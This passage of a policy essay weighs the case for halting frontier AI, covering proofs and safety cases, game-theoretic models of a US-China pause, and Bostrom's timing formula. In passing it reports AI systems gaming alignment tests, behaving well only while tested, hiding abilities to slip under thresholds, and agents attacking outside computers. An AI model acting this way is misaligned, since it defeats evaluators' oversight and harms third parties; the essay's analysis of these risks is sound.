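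However, developers would have to build systems with proof in mind, which they did not do for today's frontier models. Ammann writes that even for a neural network that controls a power grid, proving directly that the grid stays stable may not be feasible. An alternative is to find a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. AI can search for this quantity, and a small trusted program can check that it has the right properties. This works for a power grid because engineers have a precise definition of "stable".

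### Cheaper proofs, same specifications

Tegmark and Omohundro broke the work into four steps: discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they thought that writing the code and proving it correct were the hard steps. They wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. The best system they cited had automatically proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard library. AI has since written machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and it writes a lot of code.

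Human experts needed a "gargantuan effort" to build and verify one small operating system, according to Tegmark and Omohundro. If AI can do most of that work, verifying the software of a bank or a hospital may soon become affordable. ARIA is betting on this with its new programme, and the bet looks like a good one.

Specifying what to prove has not become easier to the same degree. An AI trying to prove a famous conjecture is given a precise statement that mathematicians already agree on, but no such statement exists for "this model will not harm people". Ammann observes that as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check.

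Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise a draft specification, or to find cases where two drafts give different answers. An AI reviewer would probably notice that the pump's limit resets on the hour. But someone must still decide what the limit should be, and for a general-purpose model that means settling how much risk the public will accept and whose preferences count. The reviewer must also be trustworthy, and Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain steerable through 2030.

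The demand for proof can therefore be met for many components but, in 2026, not for a general frontier model. This could change, since such a proof is logically possible. For now, though, a law requiring proof in advance would amount to an indefinite halt on frontier models, and governments would have to judge it as one.

### Weaker standards of evidence

Governments could accept less than proof. The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for scientific consensus, while most current regulatory proposals rely on safety cases or tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

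| Standard | What it can establish in 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A component meets its written specification | Whether the specification and world model are right |
| Scientific consensus | Experts agree on what the evidence shows | Much of the evidence itself, for loss of control |
| Safety case that outside auditors accept | Qualified reviewers found the argument convincing | Whether they had good grounds |
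| Tests passed | Testers found no failure in the conditions they tried | Rare failures, new conditions and deception |

A consensus that an AI system is safe would be only as reliable as the methods used to assess it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to pass. Cotra thinks the current enthusiasm for auditing is ahead of the science.

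Other industries have used safety cases for longer than the AI industry has. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how they are made. Engineers draw a boundary around the system, define the conditions in which it will operate, identify the risks, reduce them and collect evidence. They usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. The work starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service.

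Long argues that engineers run into unsolved scientific problems when they apply these steps to advanced AI. The Hugging Face incident illustrates part of the difficulty. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers, so the harm would have fallen outside a boundary drawn around the test environment.

Showing that an AI is safe would also take a lot of evidence. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers how a developer might get existential risk down to 0.25%. Even on very optimistic assumptions, the developer would need evidence 13 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is not. That figure implies a starting risk of about 3%. An 80% chance that the AI is safe may be fairly easy to reach, but getting from there to 99.75% would take evidence about 100 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is not.

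Outsiders can't yet check much of this. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check*, notes that nobody outside a lab can confirm that the model in use is the one auditors tested, or that the test record is complete. The cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues propose for treaties could help. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and pre-release safety evidence among the gaps in regulation.

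Passing tests is the easiest standard to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help. This is fairly weak evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles, because a car that failed exactly once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a perfect run. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure, and the result would hold only if the roads stayed the same. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also behave well until the test is over.

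### The dispute over pacing by safety cases

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) examines a popular plan for using this evidence. To deploy a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to stop development until it dealt with their concerns.

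Westover first argues that this would stop development too late, like a driver heading towards a cliff who plans to brake near the edge. Even if a magic box could identify exactly which deployments would cause direct harm, a company could develop dangerous methods that it never deployed, and a rival state could steal them. A sudden halt would also leave little time for international negotiations. Other countries also have more reason to believe a company that slows down today than one that promises to stop when things become dangerous.

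Westover's second argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". If he is right, then in the comparison of campaign demands, the risk under the partial measure (RP) would be hardly lower than the risk with no measure (R0). It could be higher if the approval made governments less watchful.

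Westover also lists the opposite danger, that safety cases might hold up development for too long. Which of the two happens would depend largely on what auditors do when they are unsure, so a law that doesn't settle this could lead to either. The rule does very little if they approve, but if they refuse, nobody can deploy a dangerous model until the science matures, which amounts to an indefinite pause.

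In his November outline, Amodei favours thresholds tied to safety measures. As Lifland quotes it, governments would block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This approach is attractive because restrictions take effect as models become dangerous, and a company that wants to continue has a strong reason to invest in safety.

The outline avoids part of Westover's first argument because it covers training and internal use as well as public release, and its risk assessments include security. Westover published the argument on the same day and did not direct it at the outline. Regulators could also set the thresholds low enough to leave a margin for error. But they would still be planning to slow or stop development later, and a margin helps only if they know roughly how fast capabilities are growing.

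It does not answer the second argument, because somebody has to decide which safety improvements "correspond" to a new capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as believing that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. The success of current safeguards is therefore weak evidence that safeguards will work on the models the higher thresholds are meant to catch.

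Westover and Lifland both want to keep risk assessment. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, despite expecting their decisions to be contested, because the alternative is to trust the companies. Westover wants to start slowing AI development now, for example by limiting the compute used for AI research, and to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

If a model breaks into a computer network once during testing, evaluators know it can, but they can't conclude from any number of tests without a break-in that it never will. Capability thresholds are therefore better suited to imposing restrictions than to lifting them. Even then, a model that hides its abilities during testing could stay below every threshold.

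## Whether governments would agree and keep the agreement

Inspections are of little use unless governments want a halt and continue to want it. If the danger from AI is large enough, rivals could agree to one, because racing would not always be in their interest. Many critics assume that rivals could never agree because each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

### When waiting is the better choice

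Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries that could each build superintelligence. From one country's point of view, building it first carries a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that favours it. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the world order favours the rival. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the eventual order is somewhere between those two outcomes.

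Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the country's own order a value of 1 and the shared order a value of w. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9w. The country should then wait if w is above 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, which means it thinks the shared order would be more than about 56% as good as its own.

If the rival rushes, the answer changes, because waiting is worth at most 0.4, even to a country that likes the rival's order as much as its own, while getting there first is worth 0.5. The next table completes the example with invented values. The shared order is worth 0.7, the rival's order 0.2, and each country has an even chance of winning a race.

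| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Rushing has the higher value here only if the rival also rushes, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have the higher value in both columns. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan, but any of them can desert to catch a hare. If both countries face the same values, both waiting and both rushing are stable outcomes, because neither country gains by switching alone.

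Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. With the values in the table, a country should wait if it thinks there is more than a 62% chance that its rival will wait. Suppose each government is 70% confident that the other will wait, but its advisers persuade it that agreement is impossible and its confidence falls to 50%. Both would then rush, and the advisers would seem to have been right. Inspections can help even if they are far from perfect, because they only need to raise confidence above the threshold. The threshold would fall to about 40% if the shared order were worth 0.9.

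The result does not hold if one government doubts the danger. Suppose it thinks that building superintelligence carries a 5% risk of extinction and that waiting would cut this to 1%. It should then wait only if w is above 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, which means it must value a shared order almost as much as its own. Carlsmith points out that such a government might not even want a deal that bound both sides, which makes it harder to deal with than a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence of the danger might change its mind, but better inspections would not.

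The halt also has to make AI safer. If waiting reduced the risk only to 30%, w would have to exceed 0.71. If it left the risk at 50%, no shared order could be good enough to justify waiting. A government's willingness to wait therefore depends partly on progress in safety research.

Some assumptions make cooperation easier than in the basic example. One is that a second racer adds to the total risk, since two separate projects may fail in different ways. Suppose the risk is 60% if one country races and 80% if two do, and a country values its own order at 1 and its rival's at 0.5. With an even chance of winning, joining the race is worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to that country, while staying out is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it should stay out even if its rival races.

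### The agreement in Plan A

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, tries to describe in detail a deal that both countries might accept. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they think it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

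Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario it describes, explains why China might agree to an enforced tie in AI. In the scenario, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces the American president that the United States cannot control AI while racing China. China's leaders would share the American fears about moving too fast, and because China is behind, a tie would improve its position.

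The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides audit. The planners estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Companies would keep training models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In 2035 they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, use those models to work on alignment for five years, and resume in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

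Plan A limits the delay because its planners expect the agreement to decay. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The planners also set a limit because they calculate that a government secretly using the untraced 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A is therefore a long pause with a planned end, which is less than a maximal demand.

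If the agreement collapsed early, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the race after a breakdown would be much faster and more dangerous. This matters little if the default race is 99% likely to kill everyone, as some people think, but for someone who puts that risk at 10%, a breakdown could greatly increase it. In response, the planners propose mutually assured compute destruction, a threat to destroy the computing power of a country that breaks the deal.

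The threat works only against cheating that the other side can detect. In the discussion under the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one participant considered a case in which someone found a way to build superintelligence with very little compute and both governments learned of it. Each could then run it in secret. The agreement would survive only if both were so worried about losing control that they refused to use it, even knowing that the other might. That would be a stag hunt in which neither side could check on the other, and it would require far more belief in the danger than signing the original deal does.

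### How long the agreement could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models what it would take to sustain a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge developed at the leader's frontier (diffusion).

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap G, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is:

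T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

Here u measures diffusion relative to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, so the follower that was six months behind would need 12 months.

This would give a leader more room to pause alone than MIRI's estimate of about six months. The AI Futures Project gives a similar reason for slowing American companies first. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable methods to steal. But Gan took the 12 months as an assumption from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards from it to calculate that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the follower did nearly everything itself, it would catch up in about six months.

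During an agreed pause, neither country improves its models, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity therefore doubles every year. The longer the pause lasts, the faster the country that is behind could catch up by breaking the agreement, because the gap stays the same while its compute grows. It would need 12 months if it cheated on the first day, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year and 5.74 months if it cheated after two.

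The leader also has less and less time to discover the secret project and restart its own work. Requiring inspectors to find a breakout within ten months would be good enough at first but useless a year later.

**What monitoring has to achieve.** Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out undetected and 0.6 if it waits while its rival gets away. If a country is caught in time, the other restarts and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Let P be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating does not pay if:

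1.0 × P + 3.2 × (1 − P) ≤ 2.5

P, the chance of catching a cheat, therefore has to be at least 32%, which is surprisingly low. At that minimum, a determined cheat would still succeed about two-thirds of the time, but the agreement holds because cheating isn't worth the risk of being caught.

Reaching the same 32% takes more monitoring when the window is shorter, because inspectors have to find the project sooner. At the start, enough monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. By month 24 the reduction is 1.80, which is more than the 1.5 each gains from cooperating instead of racing, so both would rather let the agreement end. The reduction equals the gain at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long.

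| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

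Half-price monitoring, in the second row, is more effective than it looks. It would protect practically the whole of the proposed 36-month pause, because after month 31.8 a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

An indefinite pause has no scheduled restart to help sustain cooperation. If compute keeps growing and everything else in the model stays fixed, catch-up time keeps falling towards zero and cooperation must eventually fail. Governments could delay this with cheaper monitoring or a faster response, or they could stop adding chips. A participant in the Plan A discussion favours severe limits on the supply of compute and thinks they could often gain 15 to 30 years. Gan's model somewhat supports putting such limits in the agreement, since compute growth shortens catch-up time.

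Demanding near-total verification would make matters worse in this example, because catching 90% of breakouts within the first 12-month window would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

**How much depends on the assumptions.** Gan stresses that these dates are not forecasts. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. That cost includes money and effort but not the danger of exposing military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman considered the main obstacle to arms control.

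The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to reach AI better than any human scientist. If all that mattered was reaching that level first, the follower would gain much less by breaking out of the pause.

Whether an agreement holds also depends on how dangerous AI is, and it could fail if the countries fear a race too much or too little. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the model's own simulation gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather accept defeat than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4. If AI is much safer than in the simulation, the countries gain too little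 from cooperating to justify the monitoring.

Gan and Carlsmith reach different conclusions about incentives largely because they disagree about how dangerous it is to break out alone. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from doing so at 20%, which makes breaking out tempting and the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the same formula, a risk above 34% would make a successful breakout worth less than keeping the agreement, and the game would become a stag hunt. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore provide some of the deterrence that negotiators expect from inspectors.

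An agreement that holds could greatly reduce the risk. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, 27% after a mutual pause of 12 months and 7% after one of 24 months. A leader that paused alone for 12 months would reduce the risk to 29%, so the main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. However, these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower then continues at its own level of safety, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

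### Domestic rules that can backfire

A government that cannot get an agreement might slow its own companies anyway. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could require this today with almost no preparation, and in August 2026 it published several tentative proposals. One would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety work, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research. The most ambitious would cap each company's risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

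Gan simulates these kinds of rules with a follower that keeps racing the leader. In the simulation, limits on risk and on the use of new models make the leader's own project safer but raise the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world.

| Rule in the leading country | Risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| None, full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
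| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Delay before new models can do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

The ceiling and the delay slow the leader most when its models are already very capable. The follower then has time to catch up, and the world spends longer with two dangerous projects instead of one. A fixed division of compute spreads the delay over the whole period and allows much more safety research.

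The second column of results shows how much this finding depends on who is assumed to end the danger. If both countries carry on to the end, the ceiling makes almost no difference and the delay helps slightly. The division of compute does best of the three under either assumption, so there is reason to prefer it as a first domestic measure. A campaign that treats every slowdown as equally good could end up with the ceiling or the delay instead.

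### What states have given up before

These models leave out most of what makes governments agree or refuse. The historical evidence is more encouraging than many people expect. States have started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage.

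Cases of restraint are easy to overlook, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent better than the ones that nobody built, and they tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

A list of abandoned projects is weak evidence that governments would give up AI. Many ended because of cost, technical doubts or quarrels between officials, and only a few because of concern about the risks. The list also leaves out the dangerous technologies that states went ahead and built, so it can't show how often states give up such technologies.

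AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier with earlier technologies. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed years of spending before it could do anything useful, and a single government could cancel it. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from every generation of models, and many are working on the next. Public aversion has helped to stop some technologies, however, and aversion to AI is becoming more common.

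### Voters and governments in late 2026

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 8% thought AI was developing too slowly and 64% thought it was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error is 2.9 points, so there is little doubt that a majority held this view.

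In the poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten Americans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Many presumably want both. The poll did not ask whether they wanted a halt. A president who promised to control AI without giving up the American lead could appeal to most of them without halting its development.

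Neither party has a clear mandate on AI. 67% of adults disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of it, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to deal with it, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which may make regulation easier to pass, but an international agreement still depends mainly on the president. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress in September as divided and inactive on AI, and thought major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

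Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei and other executives called for in September. He blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about "things that won't happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, PBS News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!"

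Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Chinese state media described the proposal as an American strategy of containment, and European governments also ruled out a halt.

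In the stag hunt, Trump sounds like the player who doesn't believe in the danger and values winning very highly. Chinese officials object because they suspect that the "shared" order would really be an American one, and Amodei gave them grounds by repeating that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. Brosi Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that the proposal was an attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead.

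This reaction is only limited evidence against Plan A, which offers China equal treatment, but it weakens the argument that China would welcome a tie because it is losing. A government that expects to catch up soon has less reason to accept a pause now. By Gan's figures, a closer contest would also be harder to police.

Public refusals can change quickly. Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two leaders also promised to speed up work on communications for military crises (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). A few days later, Trump signed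 a voluntary accord with AI companies.

None of this limits what either country may build. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini before the summit that an agreement was "a long way" off, because the two sides had not settled basic matters such as which models to test and how. But they would have to settle such matters in regular talks, and an incident channel could let each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger.

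The United States has already shown that it can act quickly against its own frontier AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. The models were available again on 1 July. But withdrawing a product for less than three weeks is much easier than stopping research for years, and it did not require China's cooperation.

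It lacks a president who wants a halt and a rival willing to join one. The earlier comparison of campaigns used an invented 20% chance of adoption in calculating a value of 0.1 for q. That 20% looks too high for a worldwide halt before the next American president takes office in January 2029, unless a serious incident changes minds in both governments. A limited agreement on testing or incidents is considerably more likely, because both governments have already agreed to talk about AI without accepting that anyone should slow down.

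## What a pause without an end date costs

Even if governments agree to a halt and it works without cheating or side effects, they still have to decide when to end it. Each year of waiting gives researchers more time to make advanced AI safer, but it also postpones the benefits of safe AI, and some people will die before those benefits arrive.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering dangerous surgery. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but not for too long, because the disease could kill them first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that cause most of those deaths. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations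 for later work.

He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If building it now has a chance x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

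The 97% figure is less persuasive than it looks. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die, so the same formula would justify killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost nobody would accept that, which suggests that even people now alive care about more than their average life expectancy.

His timing model is more useful, because most supporters of a halt want to build superintelligence eventually. In the model, the best time to wait is:

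t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe at the start and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The other two symbols are the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%) and after it (m₁, or 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay at all. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for a range of cases:

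| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 58 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The speed at which risk falls matters more than its starting level. If risk halves every year, raising the starting risk from 20% to 99% adds only 2.3 years to the best wait. The formula also implies that people should stop waiting once further waiting would lose more lives than it saved. This happens at the same remaining risk whatever the starting level, about 3% if risk halves every year and about 19% if it falls by 10% a year.

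Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but this depends on what people value. If the starting risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 14 years in the basic model, 76 years if people discount the future at 3% a year, and 27 years if they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good. These assumptions change the best wait much less when safety research is fast.

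He also expects risk to fall fastest once developers have a system with human-level abilities and can study it before releasing it widely. He therefore advises moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years. On this view, a one-year pause now would improve safety less than a one-year pause just after developers reach that point. Amodei gave a similar reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. The advice is risky, though, because companies and governments would race to the most dangerous point, and the plan depends on them stopping there.

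In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That fairly describes Bostrom's advice for the years before human-level AI, but it is less fair to the whole paper, in which Bostrom favours a pause at the end and does not endorse any particular policy.

### Counting more than the people now alive

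Carlsmith thinks that ignoring future people here would be a glaring moral omission. He applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole, which also faces a background risk of destruction from dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He puts this risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, compared with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%.

For individuals, Carlsmith uses a death rate of 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. He considers Bostrom's 2.5% much too high but has not fully worked out why the two figures differ. The main reason seems to be that Bostrom divides one by the 40 years the average person has left, as if people died at the same rate at every age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which supports Carlsmith's rate for a pause of a few years. Over several decades,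 the people now alive would grow old and their death rate would rise above 0.75%.

If safe superintelligence would remove both background risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore supports a delay of at least a few years and potentially much longer, but warns that campaigners can set the standard for restarting too high, for example by requiring formal proof of safety.

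Binder (2021) had given a similar warning in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, expressing surprise at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder added that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

### An invented example

Suppose the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year (about 26% over each full year). After t years it is 0.2 × e^(−0.3t). At first it falls by about 6 percentage points a year, far more than either background risk. To a first approximation, delay stops paying when the yearly fall equals the background risk:

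- For people now alive: 0.06 × e^(−0.3t) = 0.0075, so t = ln(8) / 0.3, or about 7 years.
- For civilisation: 0.06 × e^(−0.3t) = 0.001, so t = ln(60) / 0.3, or about 14 years.

The next table adds the background risk during the halt to the risk from AI when it ends.

| Length of halt | Risk from AI at the end | Total risk to a person now alive | Total risk to civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
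| 7 years | 2.4% | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| 14 years | 0.3% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 41 years | About one in a million | 26% | 4.0% |

The last row illustrates Carlsmith's warning. A government that insisted on a risk of no more than one in a million would have to wait 41 years, even if research never slowed. People now alive would be worse off than if it had never imposed a halt, and the risk to civilisation would be more than twice as high as after 14 years. A standard of proof could take even longer to meet, or be impossible.

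Waiting too long is much less harmful to civilisation than not waiting at all. A pause would have to last more than 220 years before the background risk to civilisation reached the 20% risk that the pause was meant to avoid. For people now alive, the equivalent is about 30 years. Much of the disagreement about very long pauses is about which of these figures matters more.

Bostrom's formula shows how the best delay changes with the assumptions. In every row of the table except the last, one assumption is that superintelligence removes all background risk.

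| Change to the example | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 14 years |
| Starting risk is 40% | 9 years | 16 years |
| Risk falls at 10% a year | 11 years | 30 years |
| Risk falls at 3% a year | None | 61 years |
| Background risk is twice as high | 5 years | 11 years |
| Superintelligence removes only half the background risk | 9 years | 16 years |

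If safety research progresses slowly, at 3% a year, people now alive gain too little from waiting to make up for the deaths in the meantime, while civilisation gains enough to justify waiting for decades. If Lifland is right that the safety work will take many years, the case for a long halt depends heavily on the interests of future generations.

Research could also stall completely, say after three years, with the risk stuck at about 8%. Waiting longer would then help only if progress resumed. If ten more years offered some chance of a breakthrough that removed nearly all the remaining risk, that chance would have to be at least 11% for the wait to benefit civilisation, and at least 88% for it to benefit people now alive. An agreement that lasts until AI is safe would keep everyone waiting whether or not the chance met these thresholds.

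The world may grow more dangerous during a pause. Carlsmith thinks AI could raise the risk of a biological catastrophe by giving more people dangerous skills, and a halt on new models would leave existing ones in use. If the background risk to civilisation rose to 1% a year, the best delay in the example would fall from 14 years to 6. Medical progress would lengthen the best delay. Bostrom calculates that if people expected the risk of death from ageing to drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay does now.

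The best date also differs from person to person. In the example, anyone with a yearly chance of dying above about 7.5%, which includes many very old or gravely ill people, would do best with no delay. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally shorten the wait. Some of them might still prefer a longer one for their grandchildren's sake.

The comparison of campaigns in the second section left out these harms. It put the risk under a successful maximal demand (RM) at 5%, but an additional risk of 0.1% a year would raise that by nearly 5 percentage points over a 50-year halt.

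### Whether a halt would become permanent

All this assumes that governments would end the halt at the right time, which Matthew Barnett doubts in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Barnett notes that some moratoriums on technology end quickly, like the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 one on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and a partial American one on genetic screening in 2013. Others become lasting laws. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty, and many countries still ban human cloning and heritable gene editing.

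Barnett put the chance of a legal halt that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end, at between 10% and 50%. He saw three ways it could happen:

- Governments could ban advanced AI outright, out of the kind of fear that people have of cloning.
- They could keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant.
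- They could regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it. American nuclear power has barely grown since 1990, although new plants are legal.

He thought the pause would naturally be extended, because nobody could prove a new system safe and governments would fear a sudden jump in capabilities when they lifted it. People who wanted to protect their jobs might also campaign to keep it.

The examples show that a halt can last, but they give little support for a figure as high as 50%. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban wanted it to last, so it didn't become permanent by accident. A ban on cloning people costs the economy very little, while a ban on advanced AI would give up huge profits. Germany is the best example for Barnett's case because an important industry lost out, though the country could buy energy from other sources.

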